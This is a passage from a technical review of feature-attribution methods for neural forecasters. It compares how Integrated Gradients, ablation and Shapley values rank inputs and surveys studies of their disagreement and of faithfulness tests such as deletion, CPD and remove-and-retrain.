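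But the share may have been right. In an additive model, removing the whole group would give the same small total. Promotion will also get little credit in the forecasts for an item that is always on promotion if the baseline comes from days with promotions. The preprint doesn't compare the two methods' shares for the same forecasts, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem came from adding up the scores and how much from the baseline.

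The proposed alternative reveals the groups in a fixed order. Kechyn emphasises that the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the forecast and its baseline. But this is true for every order, including orders that give opposite rankings, so an exact total doesn't show that the split is right. Kechyn acknowledges that the shares depend on the order and the baseline, and presents this as a trade-off for an exact, directly measured result. Averaging over all orders would also give an exact total from measured forecasts, and with three groups it would take eight runs of the model instead of four.

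Kechyn also tested whether the scores reflect the model's behaviour by hiding or revealing parts of the input in order of importance and comparing the effect on the forecast with that of a random order. Across 30 randomly chosen series, the average advantage over random order was 0.217 for hiding (deletion) and 0.271 for revealing (insertion). Both results were statistically significant and changed little when Kechyn repeated the test with different background samples. The advantage varied a lot between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the insertion results were roughly normally distributed, the importance order would do worse than a random one on about one series in four.

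These results probably don't apply to the new method. The test ranks individual input positions, whereas the new method reveals groups in order and scores only groups. The preprint also says that the test used a random SHAP background, which the new method doesn't need. The test therefore appears to have evaluated the gradient-based SHAP scores, although another passage says that these were kept only for charts and for a separate analysis of promotions. If so, the test supports the individual scores, which the preprint avoids summing, and the new group scores remain untested.

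The separate analysis compares the average absolute score on promotion days with the average on other days. It covers 40 series with promotions on 15% to 85% of days. The median ratio was 1.02 and the mean was 2.70, and about a fifth of the series had a ratio above 2. Kechyn concludes that the model relies heavily on promotions for a minority of series and very little for most.

A ratio near 1 is weak evidence that the model relies little on promotions. Suppose the scores cover only the promotion data, and the model adds a fixed amount w to the forecast for each promotion day in the window. If half the days in the background data have promotions, each promotion day scores w/2 and each other day scores −w/2. The ratio is then 1 for any w. If only a fifth of the background days have promotions, the ratio is 4 for the same model. If the scores also cover past sales, the ratio partly reflects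 sales rather than promotions.

The model also receives only past promotions, because Kechyn assumed that a retailer might not know its future schedule. Last week's promotions may be of little use for predicting next week's sales, even if next week's promotions have a large effect on those sales.

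## How far the rankings differ in practice

The toy forecaster shows that Integrated Gradients, ablation and Shapley values can rank the same inputs differently, but not how often they do so in trained models. Most measurements so far come from classifiers and from data that are not time series. Studies also use different measures of agreement, and the same rankings can look much more alike under one measure than under another.

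### Six measures of agreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) begins with interviews with 25 data scientists at three US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly looked at the top five to ten inputs and cared about which inputs were on the list, their order and their signs. All but one thought the sizes of the scores could not be compared across methods. That is too pessimistic for the three methods here, which all give scores in megawatts when they explain the same load forecast.

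The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the k highest-ranked inputs:

- **Feature agreement** is the share of the k inputs that appear on both lists.
- **Rank agreement** is the share that appear on both lists in the same position.
- **Sign agreement** is the share that appear on both lists with the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same sign.

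The other two measures, Spearman's rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, apply to any set of inputs the user chooses. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of input pairs that both methods put in the same order.

The toy forecaster shows how much depends on the measure. Its highest-ranked scores are all positive, so the two measures that involve signs add nothing here. For the other four, with k = 2:

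| Measure | IG and Shapley values | IG and leave-one-out | Shapley values and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

IG and leave-one-out rank the same two inputs highest but in opposite orders, so they agree perfectly on the top two by a measure that ignores order and not at all by one that compares each position.

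Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods: IG, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), input × gradient, and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one prediction). They did not include ablation. One of their models was a neural network that predicted whether a criminal defendant's risk score was high or low. It was trained on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 defendants with seven features each.

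On this network, IG agreed strongly with input × gradient and much less with plain gradients and SmoothGrad. The formulas suggest this pattern, because plain gradients and SmoothGrad don't include the input's distance from the baseline. Fourteen of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants.

Chance agreement makes some of the COMPAS results hard to interpret. COMPAS has only seven features, so any two top-five lists share at least three, and feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Two random rankings would average 0.71. Krishna and colleagues count anything below 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement, but a value just above that threshold is barely better than chance. Rank agreement is more informative here, because random rankings would average only 0.14.

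Agreement was lower for an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic from about 44 words each. With k = 11, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, compared with about 0.02 for random rankings. KernelSHAP's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.11.

On photographs, KernelSHAP and LIME had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored patches of each image, while IG and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored unit could explain the difference. Unit size may contribute, as it does when a forecaster's cells are combined into groups, but the two comparisons also used different attribution methods.

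### How practitioners choose between rankings

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people five pairs of conflicting explanations from the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. About half the participants had also taken part in the interviews. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and input × gradient 7.0% of the time.

A third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better. Just under a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

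Choosing the more intuitive ranking makes it harder to discover that a model behaves unexpectedly. If a load forecaster relied heavily on a faulty sensor, the ranking that revealed this would look wrong.

Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as fidelity to the model. The study's figure of 86% for practitioners who rely on ad hoc rules or are unsure what to do is therefore based on 12 of these 14 participants.

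### Scaling, encoding and baselines

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, by Koenen and Wright, repeats the COMPAS comparison and finds similar disagreement between rankings. But when they compared the scores for one feature at a time across defendants, the scores from most methods other than plain gradients were highly correlated. They argue that the methods largely detect the same effects but measure them from different baselines.

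They tested this with artificial data in which the outcome was the sum of separate effects of 12 inputs, plus noise. They trained 200 networks for each setting and correlated each input's scores with its true effects over 1,000 test cases. They used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the relationship between two sets of numbers follows a straight line.

Data scaling mattered most for methods that use a baseline of zero. Standardising an input makes zero its average, so a zero baseline represents an average case. If a load series that ranges from 700 to 1,300 MW is instead divided by its largest absolute value, it would run from 0.54 to 1, and a zero baseline would still mean no load. With this scaling or no scaling, scores from zero-baseline methods became less accurate and less stable as the effects became more nonlinear. Using each input's average as the baseline corrected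 this for IG.

Encoding had a similar effect on categorical inputs. Numbering the categories, as in Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, gives them an order they don't have and makes a zero baseline mean Monday. Giving each category its own zero-or-one column worked better. With standardised numerical inputs and separate columns for categories, most methods' scores closely followed the true effects, apart from those of plain gradients and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation.

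A high correlation of this kind does not guarantee similar rankings. In one of Koenen and Wright's examples, two inputs X₁ and X₂ have the same linear effect, but their averages are 0 and 2. Suppose they equal 0.5 and 2.1 in one case. With a zero baseline, their scores are 0.5 and 2.1, so X₂ ranks first. With their averages as the baseline, the scores are 0.5 and 0.1, so X₁ ranks first. Yet across all cases, each input's two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, because they differ by a constant.

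Another of their simulations tested rankings directly by comparing each method's top 10 inputs with the 10, out of 20, that affected the outcome. Plain gradients, which had failed to track the size of effects, identified the relevant inputs almost perfectly when the effects were linear. IG with an average baseline did noticeably worse than methods that average over many baselines, although the two had performed almost identically in the correlation tests.

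Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. In their simulations, only the baseline could make IG and Shapley values differ, because the data had no correlated inputs or interactions. The two methods can differ more in forecasting models with saturation and redundant lags.

### One prediction or many

Different methods' rankings often agree better when averaged over many predictions than for a single one. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation to Shapley values, on a network that detects brief awakenings in sleep recordings. For most channels, the two methods' scores over time were only weakly correlated, but their overall rankings of the channels were very strongly correlated. A user could therefore rely on either method to find out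 which channels mattered overall, but not at which seconds.

Quite different methods can also agree strongly. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) ranks inputs by splitting a model's output into the effects of single inputs and of their interactions. On tabular datasets such as bicycle rentals and house prices, its global rankings had mean Spearman correlations of 0.91 with TreeSHAP, an exact Shapley method for decision trees, and 0.93 with both KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP on neural networks.

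Agreement may also depend on what the network predicts. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) found that, for networks trained on relational databases, agreement depended more on the task than on the architecture, and was high among most methods when the networks predicted a number. Forecasters also predict numbers, so the low agreement Krishna and colleagues found for classifiers may overstate how much the methods disagree in forecasting, though database columns are usually less redundant than neighbouring hours of load.

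### Time series and the position of the window

A comparison between two methods is hard to interpret if either one gives unstable rankings. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) tested permutation, ablation and IG for this instability in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*. They didn't measure how well the three methods agree.

They used five datasets of short series, including electricity demand and heart signals, and three networks: an LSTM, a Transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the series. They placed each series in a larger table of random noise, near the start, in the middle or near the end. For each method, they ranked the cells of the real series and compared the rankings across the three positions. These are Kendall's correlations, averaged here over the five datasets:

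| Method | LSTM | TCN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Ablation | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| IG | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

For the TCN and the Transformer, moving the same series changed its ranking almost completely. A forecasting model's input window also moves forward with each forecast, so the importance of yesterday's 6 p.m. load relative to its neighbours could change from one hour to the next for no obvious reason.

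The LSTM's correlations could be high even when a method failed to locate the real series. The LSTM relied mostly on the last few time steps, and all three methods ranked those steps highly wherever the series was placed. On one of the electricity datasets, permutation had a correlation of 0.94, yet at most 4% of the cells in the real series were among its highest-ranked cells. On the same data, ablation on the Transformer found 83% to 93% of the real cells but ordered them almost at random, with a correlation of −0.05.

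Balestra and colleagues also swapped the column holding the real series with a column of noise and trained new networks. The average correlations between the rankings before and after the swap were 0.17 to 0.43 for the TCN and the Transformer. Some of this instability may come from the retraining. In the first experiment, it may also be reasonable for a network to use the same reading differently at a different position, so a changed ranking isn't always an error in the method.

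### Shapley values and ablation in share returns

*Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared Shapley values with ablation directly. The model was XGBoost, a form of boosted decision trees, rather than a neural network. It used 13 inputs, such as company size, profitability and turnover (how actively investors trade the share), to predict whether each of about 3,600 Chinese shares would beat the median return in the following month.

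The researchers trained the model on 60 months of data, tested it on the next month, and repeated this for 55 test months. They computed exact Shapley values with TreeSHAP for each prediction and averaged the absolute values. For ablation, they removed one group of inputs at a time and repeated all the training and testing.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random share that beat the median than to one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and the full model scored 0.547. The table combines their results for the seven groups, with the SHAP scores added up within each group:

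| Group | Share of SHAP attribution | SHAP rank | Change in AUC when removed | Ablation rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (returns over 3, 6 and 12 months) | 27.3% | 1 | −0.0032 | 4 |
| Turnover | 16.5% | 2 | −0.0037 | 3 |
| Size | 16.4% | 3 | −0.0092 | 1 |
| Profitability | 14.7% | 4 | −0.0051 | 2 |
| Valuation | 10.7% | 5 | +0.0009 | 7 |
| Volatility | 7.8% | 6 | +0.0004 | 6 |
| Current month's return | 6.5% | 7 | −0.0015 | 5 |

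Han and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.54 and a Kendall correlation of 0.24 between the SHAP and ablation rankings. They say SHAP ranks turnover first and size second, while ablation ranks size first and turnover third. Those SHAP positions come from ranking the 13 inputs individually, but the reported correlations match the group totals, which put momentum first and turnover second.

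How the SHAP scores are combined within each group greatly affects their agreement with ablation. If each group took the score of its highest-ranked input instead of the total of its inputs' scores, turnover would be first, size second and momentum third. The Spearman correlation with ablation would rise to 0.79 and the Kendall correlation to 0.62.

With only seven groups, the correlations are also imprecise. Two random orderings would have a Kendall correlation of at least 0.24 about 28% of the time.

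The ablation ranking is uncertain because every change in AUC is below 0.01. The 95% interval for the full model's AUC runs from 0.532 to 0.563. The study reports no intervals for the changes themselves, which could be more precise because all the models are tested on the same months. The AUC ranged from 0.544 to 0.549 across different model settings, a spread about as large as the effect of removing profitability. Size's first place is therefore fairly convincing, but the order of turnover and momentum, whose effects differ by only 0.0005, is not.

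### What a high SHAP score and a low ablation loss can mean

Han and colleagues interpret the difference between the rankings as showing which inputs can substitute for others. In their view, if an input has a high SHAP score but removing it reduces accuracy only slightly, the model uses it heavily but can get similar information elsewhere. Redundancy would produce this pattern. Han and colleagues conclude that momentum and volatility can partly replace turnover, and that nothing in the data can replace size.

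The pattern could also arise because SHAP scores here measure how much an input moves the predictions, whether or not it improves them. Valuation has more than a tenth of the attribution, yet removing it slightly raised the AUC. Han and colleagues attribute this to noise, not to substitutes. Noise could also partly explain the result for turnover, but the two rankings alone are not enough to distinguish its effect from that of substitutes.

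Removing turnover, momentum and volatility together would better test whether they substitute for one another. If they do, the joint loss should be well above 0.0065, the sum of the three separate changes. The published ablations do not include this combination.

Han and colleagues also suggest using the comparison to plan for failures in a working system. If the turnover data were suddenly lost, masking turnover in the existing model would be a better guide than retraining.

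### Studies of neural forecasters

No published study appears to have ranked the inputs of one neural forecaster with IG, group ablation and Shapley values and reported how well the three rankings agree. Several studies come close. *A Multi-Timestep LSTM Ensemble regressor for Enhanced Short-Term Runoff Prediction* (2026) compares three rankings of the inputs to a network that predicts river flow, but those rankings come from permutation, plain gradients and the network's weights. Kechyn's sales study compares an attribution ranking with a random order.

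The closest match is *Interpreting Time Series Transformer Models and Sensitivity Analysis of Population Age Groups* (Islam, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), which applied eight methods, including ablation, IG and GradientSHAP, to a Transformer called FEDformer. The model predicted two weeks of COVID-19 cases in 3,142 US counties from the previous two weeks of data. Its 13 inputs were past cases, the vaccination rate, three calendar variables and the population shares of eight age groups.

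The study compares each method's scores for the age groups with the groups' actual shares of cases. One of its measures, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), depends only on the order in which a method ranks the groups and equals 1 for a perfect match. NDCG was 0.985 for ablation, 0.971 for GradientSHAP and 0.964 for IG. The study does not list each method's ranking, but because these values differ, the methods cannot have ranked the age groups identically throughout.

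The differences may still be small. Under the usual formula, swapping only the two age groups with the most cases would reduce a perfect score to 0.968. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because a random order would average about 0.82 with these data.

The order of the inputs below first place may not mean much. Islam and colleagues report overall importance for one method, Morris sensitivity, which measures the response to small changes in each input. Past cases received 42%, and the other 12 inputs received between 4.4% and 5.3% each. If the inputs' scores were also this close together under IG and ablation, a low rank correlation between the two methods would mean little.

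### Investigating a disagreement

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey argue that many reported disagreements compare methods that calculate different things. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. The table applies it to the article on share returns:

| What to report | Share-return study |
|---|---|
| 1. Model, training and explained output | Boosted trees; SHAP explains predictions, ablation measures AUC |
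| 2. Definition, grouping and display of features | 13 inputs and seven groups; absolute scores; no stated rule for combining scores |
| 3. Baseline or reference data | Not stated |
| 4. Replacement of absent inputs | Retraining for ablation; not stated for SHAP |
| 5. Path, coalitions or sampling design | Exact calculation with TreeSHAP |
| 6. Axioms that hold or fail | SHAP scores are additive |
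| 7. Approximation, random seeds and uncertainty | Interval for AUC but not for its changes |
| 8. Check with randomised weights or labels | None |
| 9. Measure of faithfulness or stability | Ablation; SHAP shares in 50 industries |
| 10. Known failure modes | Substitution between inputs |

When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features or groups.
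2. Compare their baselines and their rules for absent inputs.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a more thorough calculation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps have not explained it.

The toy forecaster passes the first three steps because all three methods explain the same forecast using the same three inputs and baseline, and their scores are exact. The different rankings therefore come from the formulas.

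The share-return comparison fails at the first step. TreeSHAP explains the predictions of the full model, while ablation measures the accuracy of models trained on fewer inputs. Matching the groups requires a rule for combining SHAP scores, and the choice of rule alone can move the Spearman correlation from 0.54 to 0.79. At the second step, retraining without an input differs from replacing it in an existing model, and the article doesn't state which TreeSHAP rule for absent inputs it used. At the third step, the SHAP scores are exact for each trained model, but the small changes in AUC need their own intervals.

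A matched comparison would calculate both ablation losses and Shapley values from AUC, with the seven groups as players, much as the inflation study did with forecast error. The groups form 127 non-empty coalitions, so 55 test months would require 6,985 trained models, compared with 440 for the published ablation. That is feasible for small tree models. The two methods would then differ only in how they weight the same changes in AUC, so a high Shapley value for turnover combined with a low ablation loss would be much stronger evidence that other inputs can replace it.

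## Can a test decide which ranking is right?

When three methods rank the inputs of the same forecaster differently, researchers can test the rankings on the forecaster itself. Such a test should measure faithfulness, which is how closely an attribution reflects what the model computes. Nobody knows the true importance of each input to a trained network, so the tests are indirect, and their results can disagree as much as the methods do.

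### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test checks whether the inputs at the top of a ranking have a large effect on the forecast:

1. Rank the inputs by attribution.
2. Replace the highest-ranked input with a neutral value and run the model.
3. Replace the next input as well, and continue down the ranking, recording the forecast each time.
4. Average the changes in the forecast over the first K deletions. A larger average counts as a better ranking.

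An insertion test works in the opposite direction, starting from the baseline and restoring the inputs in ranked order. The best ranking is the one that returns the forecast to its original value soonest.

The table applies both tests to the toy forecaster, F(a, b, c) = min(1, 0.8a + 3.2b) + 0.3c, with zero as the neutral value:

| Ranking | Drop after one deletion | Average drop over two deletions | Average forecast over two insertions |
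|---|---|---|---|
| IG: b, c, a | 0.2 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| Shapley values: b, a, c | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Leave-one-out: c, b, a | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Each method scores best in one column. Leave-one-out is certain to score best in the first, because its top input is by definition the one whose removal changes the forecast most. Deletion is a form of ablation, so a deletion test partly measures how similar a method is to the test. A search for the order of removal that lowers the forecast fastest could optimize the deletion score without using any attribution method.

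### Two measures for forecasters

Early deletion tests were mostly for classifiers. In *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Ozan Ozyegen, Igor Ilic and Mucahit Cevik adapted them to forecasting with two measures. The first is the area over the perturbation curve for regression (AOPCR):

AOPCR = (1/H) Σ_τ (1/K) Σₖ [F_τ(x) − E F_τ(x₋₁:ₖ)].

H is the number of horizons, k runs from 1 to K, which they set to 10, and x₋₁:ₖ is the window without its k highest-ranked cells. E is an average over random replacement values for those cells, drawn from each variable's distribution.

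The second measure, the ablation percentage threshold (APT), counts how many deletions it takes to move the forecast by 10%. In simplified form, with N cells in the window,

APT_τ = min {k/N : |F_τ(x₋₁:ₖ) − F_τ(x)| ≥ 0.1 × |F_τ(x)|},

averaged over horizons and random replacements. A lower value is better, and a forecast that never moves far enough counts as 100%.

Ozyegen and colleagues tested SHAP, leave-one-out on single cells (which they call omission) and a random order, but not IG. These are their results for an LSTM that forecast household electricity use and drugstore sales, when they deleted the cells with the largest positive scores first:

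| Method | Electricity, AOPCR | Electricity, APT | Sales, AOPCR | Sales, APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.000 | 52.3% | 0.000 | 36.2% |
| Omission, series average | 0.086 | 13.0% | 0.085 | 9.3% |
| Omission, window average | 0.069 | 13.2% | 0.070 | 16.0% |
| SHAP | 0.114 | 14.1% | 0.095 | 11.7% |

SHAP scores best on AOPCR, but omission with the series average scores best on APT. The two measures cover different parts of the ranking. In an electricity window of 1,008 cells, AOPCR tests the top 1%, while APT depends on roughly the top 13%.

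With boosted trees, SHAP scored best on both measures and both datasets. Ozyegen and colleagues concluded that SHAP explained the models best overall, followed by omission with the series average. They also recommend the series average over the window average, but the test may have been biased towards the series average. For a linear forecaster, averaging over random draws from a series has the same effect as inserting the series average, so the test and that version of omission would calculate the same thing.

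### How replacement values change the winner

If the deletion test on the toy forecaster replaces each load with 0.25 instead of 0, deleting both loads has no effect, because the forecast stays at the cap. The Shapley ranking, which had the largest average drop over two deletions with 0, now has a drop of zero. Leave-one-out now has the largest drop because it ranks temperature first.

The same thing happens with real networks. *xECGArch*, a study of networks that classify heart signals, tested attribution methods with two kinds of replacement. With linear interpolation, deep Taylor decomposition scored highest for the network that examines short-term features, at 0.546 against 0.129 for a random order. With zeros, it scored 0.209, below the random order's 0.252, and input × gradient scored highest. TempShap's advantage over leave-one-out also depended on how Zhao and colleagues filled in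 the deleted cells.

It is hard to find the best replacement rule first and then use it to compare methods. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* describes a suitable rule for time series classifiers as one that changes the output substantially when it alters relevant inputs and very little when it alters irrelevant ones. Checking this directly requires knowing which inputs are relevant, which is what the attribution methods are supposed to find out.

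### When opposite effects cancel

Deletion tests can also give different results depending on which part of the window they remove. *WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) used two such tests on models that forecast electricity use. Comprehensiveness masks the top 5% to 15% of cells and measures how much the forecast changes, so a larger change is better. Sufficiency masks all the other cells, so a smaller change is better.

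For three of their five models, IG had the best comprehensiveness of all the methods they tested and the worst sufficiency. For iTransformer, the most accurate of the five, the scores were:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 16.1 | 24.8 |
| Ablation | 10.7 | 16.3 |
| GradientSHAP | 8.2 | 20.4 |

This pattern would arise if the ranking used signed scores. The top cells would then all raise the forecast. Removing them would lower the forecast a lot, but keeping only them would make it far too high, because the cells that normally lower it would be missing.

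Hyeongwon Jang, Changhun Kim and Eunho Yang argue in *TIMING* that this problem has led researchers to underestimate IG. Suppose four cells move a linear forecast by +30, −30, +10 and +10 MW. Removing the two most influential cells together leaves the forecast unchanged, while removing the two weakest lowers it by 20 MW. A test that removes the top two cells would therefore give a better score to a ranking that puts the weakest cells first.

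Jang and colleagues replaced this test with cumulative prediction difference (CPD), which adds up the size of the change at every step:

CPD = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁,

where k runs from 0 to K − 1 and xₖ is the input without the k cells that have the largest absolute scores. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes in the model's outputs. In the example, CPD is 60 for the two strongest cells and 20 for the two weakest. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), removes the lowest-ranked cells first, so smaller values are better.

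The choice of measure reversed the result for IG on a network that predicts deaths in hospital:

| Ranking | Predictions unchanged after masking 10% of cells (lower is better) | CPD over 50 cells (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, signed scores | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| IG, absolute scores | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Extrmask, a learned mask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

TIMING is also the name of the paper's modified version of IG. Ordinary IG with a zero baseline scales the whole window up from zero, so the model never receives an input with some hours at their actual values and others at zero. TIMING keeps randomly chosen segments at their actual values, scales the rest up from zero as IG does, and averages each cell's score over the cases in which that cell is scaled.

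In the toy forecaster, TIMING's scores would fall between those of IG, which moves all the inputs together, and leave-one-out, which moves one at a time. Suppose whenever one load moves, the other has a 50% chance of moving too. Last week's load would get (0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.1, yesterday's load (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.5, and temperature 0.3. The scores add up to 0.9 instead of 1.3. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that TIMING gives up completeness.

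TIMING had the highest CPD on all six real datasets when zeros replaced the deleted cells, beating the next-best method by 1.0% to 109.8%. But when averages replaced them, it only tied with GradientSHAP on the hospital data, where both scored 0.250. Since TIMING and IG both used a zero baseline, a deletion test that inserts zeros may favor them.

CPD prevents cancellation, but its result can still depend on K. In the toy forecaster, nothing cancels because every deletion lowers the forecast or leaves it unchanged, yet CPD would still favour leave-one-out for K = 1 and Shapley values for K = 2. Jang and colleagues also warn that a method could inflate its CPD by alternating positive and negative cells. Their experiments used only classifiers, so they do not show how the measures would rank methods on a forecaster.

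A more recent preprint does test a forecaster. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, explained MOMENT, a pretrained forecasting model, on four datasets. They ranked past time steps, replaced the top ones with the dataset average, and counted the horizons that passed two conditions. The forecast had to change by at least a minimum percentage, and it had to change more than it did after removing random or low-ranked steps by a set margin. These are the percentages of horizons that passed:

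| Method | Oil temperature | Exchange rates | Influenza | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| IG | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| TimeSHAP, a Shapley method for sequences | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| Semantic flow, their own method | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |

IG had the highest pass rate on the influenza data, 76.1%. It scored higher than TimeSHAP on two datasets and lower on the other two, so the test gives no general reason to prefer either method.

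Li and colleagues call these results preliminary and do not give the thresholds behind the pass rates. Semantic flow measures how much the model's internal state changes as the window moves forward, and on the weather data it was concentrated on recent steps. The comparison does not include a simple ranking from newest to oldest, so it is hard to tell how much of semantic flow's success came from favouring recent data.

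### Retraining after deletion

A large change in the forecast after inputs are deleted may only show that the network had never seen a window with gaps in it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addressed this with a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). Researchers remove the highest-ranked inputs from every example in the training and test data, train a new model, and measure the loss of accuracy. The original study trained five models for each combination of attribution method and share of inputs removed.

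ROAR avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it has the same limitation as ablation with retraining. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that it shows whether a method finds the key features in the dataset more than it measures a particular model. If a forecaster relies on one of two identical load columns, a ranking that correctly puts that column first will appear to fail, because the retrained model can use the other. The original ROAR paper notes that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are removed.

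Redundancy may also explain a result from image recognition. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when IG or DeepSHAP was used to select which pixels to remove, retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Accuracy fell earlier with other methods. The pixels selected with IG and DeepSHAP may have been unimportant, or they may have been scattered, with neighbours that contained much the same information.

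When the researchers smoothed the scores of one of their own methods, its ROAR results improved to match those of the two leading methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR persistently favours blurred attributions. For hourly load, following a smooth ranking would remove several neighbouring hours together, while following a more scattered one would leave hours from which a new model could estimate the missing values. The smooth ranking could therefore score better even if the original forecaster relied on the scattered hours.

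*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained model can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. For example, if an attribution method ranks temperature highly only on very hot days, a load forecaster retrained without those temperatures could learn that a missing temperature means high demand.

### Planting the answer in the data

Artificial data offer another way to test a ranking, because the researcher decides where the useful information is. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) did this for classifiers in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each example was a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps, filled with random noise or artificial time series. They added 1 to selected cells if the example belonged to one class and subtracted 1 if it belonged to the other.

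They varied the arrangement of these informative cells. Some datasets had a large box of them in the middle, others had a box that moved between examples, and others had only a few informative features or time steps. Ten arrangements and seven ways of generating the background gave 70 datasets. They trained four kinds of network and compared ten methods, including IG, ablation, permutation and a sampling estimate of Shapley values.

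The main measures were precision (the share of highlighted cells that were informative) and recall (the share of informative cells that a method highlighted). The choice of network affected both more than the choice of attribution method did, and no method was clearly best. Most methods found the important time steps but not the important features within them. If a time step contained any useful information, the methods tended to give high scores to nearly all 50 of its features.

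For a load forecaster, this would mean the scores correctly show that 6 p.m. yesterday mattered but not whether temperature or price was responsible. Summing the scores over time would then give similar totals for both variables, whichever one the model used.

Ismail and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the same data. Because they knew how they had generated the background, they could replace deleted cells with realistic values. Even so, the methods that did best on this test, by causing the steepest fall in accuracy, usually had the lowest precision and recall against the planted answer.

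Their solution, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), scores each time step first, then each feature, and multiplies the two scores. When applied to plain gradients on one type of network, it raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 for the middle box and from 0.225 to 0.335 for the moving box.

Later work extended this idea to forecasting. WinTSR multiplies a cell's ablation score by the ablation score of its whole time step, and Islam and Fox ranked it first on average on all three of their datasets. But they compared the methods with masking tests, and WinTSR also calculates its scores by masking, so its ranking is weak evidence of how well it would recover a planted answer. The closest forecasting work to a planted-answer test is the testing of SHAPformer and TempShap on artificial data.

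A planted answer shows where the information is, but a network may use only part of it. In some of the datasets from 2020, more than 35% of the cells were informative. A network could classify every example correctly from a fraction of them, and a faithful method would then have low recall. The two standards can disagree widely, as the results of *TIMING* show. On one artificial dataset, TIMING had the highest CPD, 0.208, but a recall score of only 0.434, compared with 0.851 for a method called ContraLSP.

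A network may also fail to learn the planted pattern. In *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) hid a few informative features among up to about 2,000 random ones, using only 1,000 examples. They found that IG, ablation, Shapley sampling and other methods for neural networks were far from reliable when irrelevant features greatly outnumbered useful ones. But if a network had not learned which features were useful, a ranking that missed them could still describe that network correctly.

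People can disagree about the right ranking even when they know everything about the data. Suppose a load meter reports true demand plus a random drift, and a second sensor measures the drift. A good forecasting model subtracts the second reading from the first, although drift is unrelated to demand. Statisticians call the second reading a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes IG, Shapley values and permutation importance for giving such variables credit, and lists deletion tests among the methods that do the same. But the credit is correct for an engineer who wants to know whether the forecast would get worse if the second sensor failed.

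### A limit on what attributions can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines more generally whether someone who sees only the attributions can work out how the model behaves near today's input. It proves that, under certain conditions on the method, the model and the question, an answer based on IG or SHAP can fail to be better than a guess.

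The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function and baseline values. IG and SHAP satisfy both conditions. Leave-one-out and plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

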